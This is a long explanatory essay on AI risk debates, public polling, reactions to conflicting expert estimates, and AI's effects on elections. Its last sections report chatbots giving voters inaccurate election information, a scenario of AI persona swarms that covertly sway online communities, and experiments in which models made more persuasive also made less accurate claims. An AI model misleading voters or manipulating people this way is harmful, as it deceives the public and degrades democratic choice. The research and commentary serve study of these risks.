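People who fear extinction sometimes complain that attention to present harms crowds out their own concern. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, objects to critics who want to push existential risk aside or into the distant future. The editors clearly intended to do so, because they had told people to stop talking about it, but that does not show that anyone stopped.

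The evidence that talk of present harms draws attention away from extinction is no better than the evidence for the first complaint. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms. That group's fear of extinction would be a good test, but the article discusses only the effect of the extinction headlines. Existential risks appeared in about one article in fourteen, but a small share doesn't prove displacement, just as it didn't for environmental harm. The British summit counts against the complaint, and there is no evidence that donors abandoned extinction for present harms. Some of the shift in public discussion is also voluntary, since campaigners such as Trippenbach and colleagues choose to talk about jobs and children to persuade more people.

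### Measures that serve both

Both complaints would matter less if the same laws dealt with present harms and the risk of extinction. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan argued that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. People on both sides support testing AI systems before release, reporting incidents, and making companies liable for damage.

Incident reporting is the easiest policy for both groups to support. A rule that covered near misses would have required a report on the incident with the chatbot and the Chinese ship. Someone worried about present harms would see people trusting unreliable software, and someone worried about extinction would see a way for AI to start a nuclear war, but both would want to know how often such incidents happen.

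Both sides may support testing but want different tests. A test of whether a model can help design a virus will not show whether it rejects women's job applications. SB 1047's tests were for catastrophic harm, so they would have done little for those applicants. A law could require both kinds of test, but the two causes would then compete for the enforcing agency's limited number of inspectors.

Liability works better for ordinary harms than for enormous ones. Suppose that a company worth $50 billion builds a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is:

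0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion

But the company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so the most it can expect to pay is:

0.01 × $50 billion = $0.5 billion

The company bears only 1% of the expected cost, so it has far too little reason to be careful. If everyone died, it would pay nothing. Liability gives the company a much stronger reason to prevent a million-dollar fraud, because it could pay the full amount.

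People can also support a measure together while distrusting each other's reasons. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* criticises Bernie Sanders for allying with Eliezer Yudkowsky, although both men want a moratorium on building data centres. Sanders wants it because he fears mass unemployment, and Yudkowsky because he fears extinction. If the companies built abroad instead, a town worried about its water supply would still benefit, but the moratorium would do little to prevent the disaster Yudkowsky expects.

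### Measures on which they conflict

The sharpest conflict is over open-weight models. Someone who fears a catastrophe may want to restrict them, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it. But outsiders can inspect open-weight models and small firms can build on them, so someone who fears the power of a few large companies may want more such models.

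Slowing down causes a similar problem. If the leading companies agreed to delay their next models to gain time for safety research, this would be just the kind of cooperation that competition authorities normally try to prevent. Monitoring can also reduce privacy, because a company that scans every conversation for signs that somebody is making a biological weapon will also be reading what people tell its chatbot about their illnesses and marriages.

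## How does the public respond to conflicting estimates?

Politicians who choose between such measures answer to voters, and few voters can check a forecast about AI. Voters may hear that the chance of catastrophe is 0.12%, 5% or 25%, usually without being told what question the forecasters were answering. Pollsters have measured in some detail how worried people are. Psychologists have studied how people react when experts disagree, but mostly on subjects such as pollution and the climate. Only a few experiments have tried to change people's minds about AI.

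### What Americans tell pollsters

In late September 2026, just over two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought the pace was too fast, 8% thought it was too slow, and a quarter thought it was about right.

Quinnipiac University asked a blunter question the same month: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and adds these to conclude that 73% of Americans believe AI might threaten humanity's survival. They probably do, but "could potentially" covers even a tiny chance, and people can be very concerned about a disaster they think unlikely.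 In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Brian O'Neill comments that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about extinction. The researchers in the London survey also ranked malicious use first.

Roser wanted to know how much such results depend on wording, so he compared five recent surveys. He used only surveys of randomly selected people, because polls that anyone can join may be badly wrong. In one such open poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample, the figure was 3%.

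All five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but the gap varied with the answer options. Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. An AI company could therefore cite a good poll to say that a third of Americans are on its side, and a campaigner could cite another to say that fewer than a tenth are.

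Some people have no opinion to report. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that publishes interviews about AI, that around a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some questions when it is offered. Pollsters who leave out that option will count some of them as worried or hopeful.

Most of the growth in concern happened in a single year. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year and the year of the open letters, and has stayed between 50% and 52% through three more years of warnings and reassurances. Pew conducted its latest survey in June 2026, too early to measure any effect of Coxon's posts.

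Americans' views of AI are also unusual. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Most of the evidence on how people react to AI's risks comes from the United States, so it may not apply to people who start out hopeful.

### Who thinks of AI without a prompt?

A question that mentions AI and extinction together may create some of the worry it measures. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public more aware of the danger, therefore asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts "AI", "robots" and "computers" as naming AI, but not "technology". In December 2022, 7% of respondents named AI. The share rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% a year later and 24% in the latest survey.

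With 300 respondents, chance can move such a figure by about five points in either direction. The step from 12% to 15% may therefore be due to chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% is far too large for that. The respondents were volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so Roser would have excluded them. The survey's author calls the method rough and does not rely much on the 24% by itself. The trend is more reliable than any single figure, provided the same sort of people volunteered each time.

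One reader objected that people may know about the danger from AI and still think three other dangers are more likely. Another pointed out that a place in the top three doesn't measure probability. The author replied that asking for probabilities works worse, because many people give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they don't see AI as an existential risk. Karger and colleagues' test supports him, since graduates' estimates depended heavily on the format.

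Even the Observatory's question tells people to think about extinction. When pollsters ask voters which issues matter most, AI almost disappears. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Just 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, although 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. That leaves:

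27% − 25% = 2%

Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI among their main issues. Another 4% ranked AI among their main issues without expecting extinction, so they must have had other reasons, perhaps concern about jobs or data centres.

The magazine's headline goes beyond what the survey measured. A voter can care about extinction and still put the cost of housing and health care first, particularly if no candidate seems able to prevent extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

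Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger remains theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares it with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans. There is a hint of this in his own data, in which voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, where AI has already had the most influence.

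### A party divide that changed direction

In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were nearly level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. A year later, Roser reports, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned, so the gap had shifted by about 22 points in three years.

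Pew's national total was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, so it does not show the change within each party. Democrats became more worried, and Republicans must have become less worried at about the same rate.

Concern that AI could end humanity has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Whatever reassured Republicans about AI in daily life does not seem to have reduced conservatives' concern about extinction.

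Other polls from that September show wider partisan gaps than Pew's seven points in June. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The questions were different, so these figures do not mean that the divide tripled over the summer, but all three polls found more concern among Democrats than Republicans.

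One explanation is that people follow their party's leaders. The Washington Times (2026) describes a poll in which the two parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024. Two years later, under an administration that had promoted AI and removed earlier safeguards, Republicans' opinions had improved and Democrats had almost nothing favourable to say. But people can also reach such a position by reasoning, since someone who trusts the government to control a technology has reason to think it less dangerous. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Bishop, 2025) reports that the parties differ widely in how far they trust the United States to regulate AI. The polls cannot separate party loyalty from this kind of reasoning, and both may influence the same voter.

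The parties still agree on a good deal. Labow found that about eight in ten adults, including similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. The parties disagreed much more about the environment and competition with other countries.

### The public and the experts

Several teams have put the same or similar questions to experts and to members of the public.

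| Question | Public | Experts | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance that by 2050 one AI event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 35% | 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 57% | 87% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 28% | 9% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | 36% | under 1% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
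| Sees high risks and high benefits | 21.2% | 40.9% | Bao and colleagues |
| Sceptical about AI | 25.3% | 9.5% | Bao and colleagues |
| Positive about AI | 4.4% | 20.6% | Bao and colleagues |

As the first row shows, the public thinks a major disaster is much less likely than experts do, even though it likes AI less. One possible reason is that experts expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad. Bao and colleagues' finding that scientists were about twice as likely as the public to see both high risks and high benefits is consistent with this.

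The public and researchers also worry about much the same things. O'Donovan and colleagues took their list of harms from an earlier survey of the British public, and both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next concern was worse customer service, while the researchers' was that people might spend less time with one another. The groups differed in their hopes for AI, with more than a third of the public seeing no way it could improve people's lives.

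The comparison is imprecise because the British public answered in 2023, while the researchers answered in 2024 and worked in many countries. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference on any major issue between researchers based in Britain and the rest, so nationality probably explains little of the gap, but a year of news about AI may explain some of it.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, looked at how people arrive at an overall judgement. They described 71 things that AI might do or become within ten years, from creating many jobs to considering humans a threat. Each of 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts saw a random 15 of these. They rated how likely each one was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how good or bad overall. On average, each scenario received about 235 ratings from the public but only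 25 from experts:

1,110 × 15 / 71 ≈ 235 and 119 × 15 / 71 ≈ 25

The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful. The researchers then calculated how much the ratings of risk and benefit each contributed to the overall judgement. In the public's judgements, risk had half the weight of benefit. In the experts', it had a third. Suppose that both groups give a scenario 3 points for benefit and 6 for risk. If the overall judgement is simply the benefit minus the weighted risk, they reach:

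Public: 3 − 6/2 = 0

Experts: 3 − 6/3 = 1

The public would be neutral about the scenario and the experts mildly in favour, even though they agree on every fact about it, so more information about the risk would not remove the difference. Which weight is right is a reasonable question, but it is about values, and a computer science degree gives no special authority on those.

Still, both groups gave benefits more weight than risks. Brauner and colleagues cite earlier research on other technologies, which found that people usually see a useful technology as safe and a risky one as useless. That may be why the public, which doubts AI's benefits, is so negative about AI without expecting more disasters.

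### Two figures or one range?

In *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information* (1997), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave people conflicting estimates of an environmental risk and inferred from their choices how dangerous they believed it to be. People gave more weight to the more alarming estimate, so their beliefs lay closer to it than to the other.

Take the 2022 tournament's final estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for specialists. Someone who trusts both groups equally would arrive at:

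(0.38 + 3) / 2 = 1.69%

If the same person gave the higher figure twice the weight, the answer would be:

(0.38 + 2 × 3) / 3 ≈ 2.13%

The double weight is invented, but even with equal weights, the average is more than four times the lower estimate and over half the higher one. When estimates differ by orders of magnitude, a simple average is proportionally closer to the more alarming one, even without any psychological bias.

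If underestimating a danger would do more harm than overestimating it, a cautious person has good reason to prepare for the higher estimate. But Viscusi's participants appear to have believed that the risk was in fact higher, which caution alone does not justify.

People also seem to dislike conflict between experts in its own right. In 1999 the psychologist Michael Smithson compared experts who gave precise but contradictory answers with experts who agreed on a vague one. People tended to prefer the experts who agreed, even when both cases left the truth equally uncertain. Smithson called this conflict aversion.

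Responses to conflicting estimates can vary with the type of risk. In a 2011 study, Laure Cabantous and colleagues asked American insurers to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. When experts gave conflicting figures rather than agreeing on a range, the insurers tended to charge more for flood and hurricane cover but less for fire cover.

A newspaper could report the tournament as "superforecasters say 0.38%, specialists say 3%" or as "between 0.4% and 3%". If Smithson's result carries over to AI, readers will trust the second version more, even though it omits which group gave which estimate.

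A range has its own drawback, because readers must decide which part of it to believe. *Seeing What You Want to See* (2017), by Nathan Dieckmann and three colleagues, reports three studies in which people's worldviews and motives affected which values within a range they considered most likely. Skill with numbers did not account for the effect, which weakened when the researchers made the correct reading clear. An opponent of AI regulation could therefore read "between 0.4% and 3%" as "about 0.4%", and a supporter could read it as "about 3%", without either noticing. Politics might have had little influence on that choice in 2023, when liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about extinction, but it could have much more now.

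None of these experiments was about AI, and nobody appears to have repeated them with AI risk. Researchers could easily do so by showing one group of volunteers the two conflicting figures, another the range, and a third only the average, then asking everyone for their own estimate and how much they trust the experts.

### Whom people blame for the disagreement

Dieckmann had earlier studied how people explain expert disputes. In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues, 2015), 342 Americans each rated seven of 56 forecasts, one each on health, politics, terrorism, climate change, economics, crime and the environment. The forecasts looked between six months and 50 years ahead, and about 43 people rated each one. They judged how much experts disagreed about it, how complex and random the matter was, and how knowledgeable, competent, biased and candid the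 experts were.

The researchers did not ask anyone directly why experts disagree. They averaged the ratings for each forecast, then looked at which other ratings rose or fell with perceived disagreement. The answer depended on who was doing the rating:

- Among people who scored higher on tests of numeracy and reasoning, perceived disagreement went with complexity, randomness and bias. These accounted for 46% of the variation between forecasts.
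- Among those who scored lower, it went only with doubts about the experts' competence, which accounted for 11%.
- Among people who said they knew something about the subject, it went only with bias, which accounted for 25%.

People who said they knew little tended to suspect incompetence rather than bias. How knowledgeable people felt had no measurable connection with their test scores, so the suspicion of bias did not simply come from cleverer people.

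If the same holds for AI, the people who follow the debate most closely will be the most likely to attribute it to money and ideology. That would help explain why people who argue about AI for a living so often accuse one another of bias. They could still be right, since people who know a field may have seen biased experts in it, and they can cite plenty of evidence from the funding of the AI debate. But the adversarial collaboration found deep disagreement among people who had every opportunity to expose a dishonest argument, which suggests that close followers of the debate may overestimate how much of the disagreement is due to bias.

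Dieckmann and colleagues summarise earlier studies that also found a good deal of suspicion. In 1998 Johnson and Slovic showed Americans a range of estimates for the risk from a cancer-causing pollutant, and the most common explanations for the range were self-interest and incompetence. In a 2003 study, Johnson offered people three causes of expert disputes: incompetence, self-interest and a lack of scientific knowledge. More than half (55%) chose all three, another 18% chose self-interest and 14% chose a lack of knowledge.

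Education does not have a consistent effect. In the 2015 study, better-educated people were more likely to blame the difficulty of the subject. But when two Finnish researchers interviewed people about food additives in 1999, less educated people said the facts were hard to establish, while more educated people suspected self-interest. The subject may matter, because companies sell food additives, whereas many of the 56 forecasts had no obvious seller behind them. Companies also sell AI, so it looks more like food additives in this respect.

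### An audience at Harvard

Two studies have tested how people respond to hearing a case about AI's risks. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

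About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median from about 50% to about 70%.

The jump in the median overstates how much people's answers changed. People chose from seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each band as its value. The median could therefore only stay the same or move to another band, and it took only a few people changing bands to move it by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

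How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard:

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row describes only two people who changed their minds, so it is not evidence that experts found the talk unconvincing. The rest of the table shows more clearly that newcomers changed their estimates most, though all the groups had started with similar ones. Newcomers also became more confident after hearing one speaker for an hour, even though experts had argued about the same number for months without converging. Their confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the audience as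 a whole.

The audience was not typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey and 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and that people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. Their study had no comparison group, and one of its two authors gave the talk. It also measured opinions only on the night of the talk, with no later survey to show whether the change lasted.

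### Good news and bad news about energy

A larger experiment dealt with a present harm. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI saves energy and helps to cut emissions, and two read that it consumes as much energy as whole countries. Within each pair, one text came from a scientist and the other from a journalist. The fifth group, the control, read nothing.

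Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The good news raised the average by 20.5 points and the bad news lowered it by 29.4, so the same public could seem fairly hopeful or fairly gloomy depending on what it had just read:

8.5 + 20.5 = 29.0 and 8.5 − 29.4 = −20.9

The bad news also changed other opinions. People who read it rated AI's effect on humanity 10.5 points more negatively and said they would use AI less. The good news had neither effect, though it made people more interested in AI-controlled household appliances and paid chatbot subscriptions. The positive text concentrated on saving energy in buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general. That difference alone could explain why the negative text's effect spread further, so the results don't show that bad news is more powerful.

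Opinions about policy moved much less than beliefs. In the control group, support for environmental regulation of AI companies averaged 41.7 on a scale that also ran from −100 to +100. The bad news raised support by 5.4 points and the good news lowered it by 4.2, a drop small enough to be chance. However, the good news, which was about AI-controlled heating and cooling, raised support for subsidies for that technology by 15.4 points. Campaigners who want to change a law may therefore need to do more than change beliefs about the harm.

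It made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. This is some evidence against the idea that the public weighs up its sources, but neither messenger had a commercial interest in the message. The experiment does not show whether people would discount the same good news from a company that builds data centres.

Both studies show that opinions about AI can shift within minutes. In an earlier experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, five headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, while Severin Field's short texts had no clear effect on AI experts. This difference fits the Harvard result that people who knew less about the argument had more room to change their views. But no group in the energy experiment read both texts, so it measured only the effect of a single message. Most people hear both sides, and the second message may cancel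 the effect of the first or just confuse them.

### Too much to follow

This kind of confusion is one form of information overload, in which people receive more information than they can assess and so rely on shortcuts or stop paying attention. Some people respond by avoiding the news. The Reuters Institute at Oxford University found in its 2025 *Digital News Report* that 40% of people across nearly 50 countries sometimes or often did so, up from 29% in 2017. Many said the news lowered their mood or that there was too much of it.

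Those figures cover news of every kind. Nobody appears to have measured how many people avoid stories about AI, or whether conflicting estimates drive them away. The indirect evidence is mixed. If the argument were wearing people out, more of them might be choosing a neutral answer, but the share who told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited has stayed between 36% and 38% since 2023. However, a quarter of voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two issues, as people might if they had heard the warning but saw nothing they could do about it. Even those who keep reading may be affected, since alarm about disinformation can make people distrust accurate news as well.

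In the energy experiment, Brodeur and colleagues also asked participants how well informed they felt about AI and the environment, and the average answer was about 49 on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had read any of the four texts rated themselves 4 to 5 points lower than people who had read nothing. The researchers suspect that participants had not previously considered that AI can both use and save energy. People who discover that a subject is more complicated than they thought may start learning about it or give up. To find out which, researchers could show one group a single estimate of AI's risks and another group ten conflicting ones, then count how many people in each group chose to read further.

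## Were experts right to warn that AI would damage democracy?

In 2023 and early 2024, many experts expected AI-made falsehoods to disrupt elections within a year or two. Those elections have now taken place, so readers who cannot judge conflicting forecasts can check how this one turned out, whereas most warnings about AI concern future events. Researchers have found no conclusive evidence that AI fakes changed a national result in 2024. They know less about the effects of chatbots, which voters have since begun to consult, and very little about slower effects on trust and political freedom.

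### What the experts warned of

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, called misinformation and disinformation the biggest risk facing the world over the next two years. Disinformation is false information spread deliberately, while misinformation can also be an honest mistake. The forum's announcement, *Global Risks 2024* (2024), tied the danger to AI and predicted that false information and social unrest would "take centre stage" during the coming elections. *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), by the communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, collects some more extreme predictions by others, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

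In September and October 2023, the Forum asked its own network of business leaders, officials, academics and campaigners to score 34 risks from 1 to 7 for severity, meaning their likely impact on people, the economy or the environment worldwide. According to the appendix on methods in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), 1,312 people scored at least one risk, and the Forum ranked the risks by simple average. This gave a specialist in shipping the same weight as a specialist in propaganda. Nobody had to say how probable a disaster was or name an event that would prove them wrong, so the ranking is not a forecast in the usual sense.

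The top item also covered false information of every kind, including politicians' ordinary lies. AI-generated falsehoods appeared in a separate question, which asked people to pick up to five of 20 risks likely to cause a global crisis in 2024. 53% picked them, putting them second behind extreme weather. The claim that experts ranked AI disinformation as the world's greatest threat mixes up the two questions.

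False information ranked first again a year later, Delaney (2025) reported in *Disinformation and societal polarisation among top near-term risks*, and it ranked second in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). Its rank hardly changed after a year of elections without the predicted disruption. Respondents may have been thinking of falsehoods made without AI, or they may not have revised their opinions.

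Experts' views depend partly on their field. AI researchers put false information at the top of their concerns in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and the Delphi study's risk specialists put it among the five most severe risks. People who study misinformation tend to blame the audience more than the technology. In a 2023 survey by Altay and colleagues, 150 such academics named partisanship as the main reason people believe and share falsehoods. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) reports that they thought a lack of access to reliable information mattered very little. If they are right, AI that produces more falsehoods may change little, because falsehoods were already plentiful.

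Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* describes two camps that had formed by 2024. One warned of a deluge of misinformation, and the other cited social science to argue that a deluge would have little effect. The camps don't divide exactly by discipline, since some prominent sceptics are computer scientists and some of those still issuing warnings are psychologists.

### What happened in 2024

In May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reported AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024). That count was too early to be reassuring, because the 112 included elections that had not yet happened. In later, firmer counts, the researchers found 16 viral cases during Britain's general election and 11 during the European elections, according to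 Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. They found far more in the American campaign but still considered the volume "relatively moderate", according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections?* (2024).

In January 2025, Sam Stockwell, one of the researchers, told a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* that there was no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected the previous year's election results. He gave two main reasons. The first was that AI produced little of the misleading material compared with the false statements of politicians and influencers. The second was that people who watched deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of real people, often already agreed with the message, so the fakes reinforced divisions but did not sway undecided voters.

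A lack of conclusive evidence does not prove that AI-generated fakes had no effect. Researchers cannot rerun an election without the fakes, and no opinion poll would detect a fake that changed one vote in a thousand. But such a fake would change the result only in a very close race.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who see AI as a normal technology, classified every case in *Wired* magazine's database of deepfakes from elections around the world. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2024, they reported finding no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals.

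They then estimated the cost of making something similar to each of the 39 deceptive items without AI, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. In India, somebody cut the word "not" out of a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict his rival's victory. An American project that documented election misinformation found seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI-generated items. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes by more than 20 to one.

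The database probably missed some cases, and a similar list that began in September 2023 had 133 entries. Kapoor and Narayanan also counted fakes rather than viewers, so a clip seen by ten million people counted the same as one seen by a hundred. Their point about cost applies better to single clips than to mass production, since 10,000 fakes at $300 each would cost $3 million. They were also judging their own prediction that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation. But they linked to their analysis of the cases, so others can check it.

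Some harm to democracy doesn't show up in election results. Stockwell describes pornographic deepfakes of female British politicians, many of whom said the videos had distressed them. He warns that such abuse may discourage women from standing for office.

### Elections in 2025 and 2026

AI tools improved after 2024, and people found new ways to misuse them. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, lists financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, more sophisticated fakes that were harder to debunk, and efforts to corrupt the data that chatbots draw on. In October 2025, shortly before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster announced that the vote had been cancelled, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certificates. The video also showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, which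 she went on to win with 63% of the vote.

CyberScoop reports that American campaigns used deepfakes of their opponents before the November 2026 midterm elections. By then, however, much of the attention had moved to chatbots. About half of American adults now use them, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

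In the best-known test, researchers at Innovating for the Public Good, an American non-profit, put popular Google searches to seven chatbots and AI search tools. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. Fewer than half of these errors were serious. In 5.9% of all the answers, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

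The products differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven products supplied the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%:

(7 × 13.9 − 33 − 25 − 10) / 4 ≈ 7

The 13.9% is therefore not a typical voter's risk. If many more voters used ChatGPT than Claude, that risk was lower. The chatbots also refused, failed or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

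Anthropic told McQue, who reported the story for the broadcaster NPR, that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer interface. The non-profit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disputed parts of the findings, and that in NPR's own test, four of the five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for.

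Other tests had very different results. Early in 2024, expert raters judged about half of five AI models' answers to election questions inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. A 2026 review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides found error rates as high as 48%, Wilkins (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*. But in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots asked about false stories correctly debunked them about three quarters of the time. The questions and marking differed too much for these figures to show a trend.

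Assessing the harm also requires a comparison with what voters would do without chatbots. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that few people will spend hours researching their options in a county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but he thought AI tools were becoming more accurate.

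In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside chatbots' unintentional errors because they saw no clear route from them to a significant risk for society. Simon and Altay later added that friends and relatives also get things wrong, and people cope without changing their politics. That is a good reason not to expect one wrong answer to change someone's politics, but it is less reassuring about a wrong registration deadline, which party loyalty doesn't help anyone notice. No study appears to have measured how many people missed a vote in 2026 because of a chatbot.

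### Supply, quality and personalisation

In 2023, the sceptics Simon, Altay and Mercier divided the fear of AI misinformation into four claims and answered all but the one about chatbots' unintended errors. Newer research, including two large experiments published in December 2025, makes it possible to test those answers.

AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce, so there will be more of them. Sceptics reply that this matters only if people want more falsehoods than they can already find, and there is little sign that they do. False stories are already plentiful and free, but the average internet user reads very few, and a small group of highly active partisans reads most of them. Attention is also limited, so a new fake competes with everything else on the screen.

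The 2024 elections mostly support this reply. In Ghana, according to a University at Buffalo article, investigators found 171 fake accounts that used ChatGPT to promote one party and smear the opposition leader, John Mahama, who won the election.

Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues describe a different danger in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They warn that one operator could run thousands of AI personas, each with a stable identity and a memory. The personas would join online communities, learn what persuades their members and create the impression that many people share an opinion. Someone who never looks for false news might still chat with a persona in a gardening group for months.

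Simon, Altay and Mercier had considered a similar idea in a footnote, that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation, and called it entirely speculative. The idea is more plausible now that the technology is much more capable. But Schroeder and colleagues were describing what could happen, and their article is not evidence that such a campaign has changed an election.

**Quality.** AI will make falsehoods more convincing. The sceptics answer that people could already fake photographs with Photoshop and often didn't bother, because a crude fake was good enough for an audience that wanted to believe it. AI can also improve reliable news, which people read far more often. Suppose that someone reads 98 reliable articles and two false ones each month. For AI to add as many false articles as reliable ones to her reading, it would have to increase the appeal of the false ones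 by a proportion 49 times as large:

98 / 2 = 49

The estimate of 20 to 100 times that the sceptics cite is a strong argument about the overall balance of what people read, but it treats all articles as equally important. A false report that the polls have closed could do more harm than 49 accurate weather reports could offset.

The new experiments suggest that warnings about realistic fakes focused on the wrong risk. In a study published in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with factual claims. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

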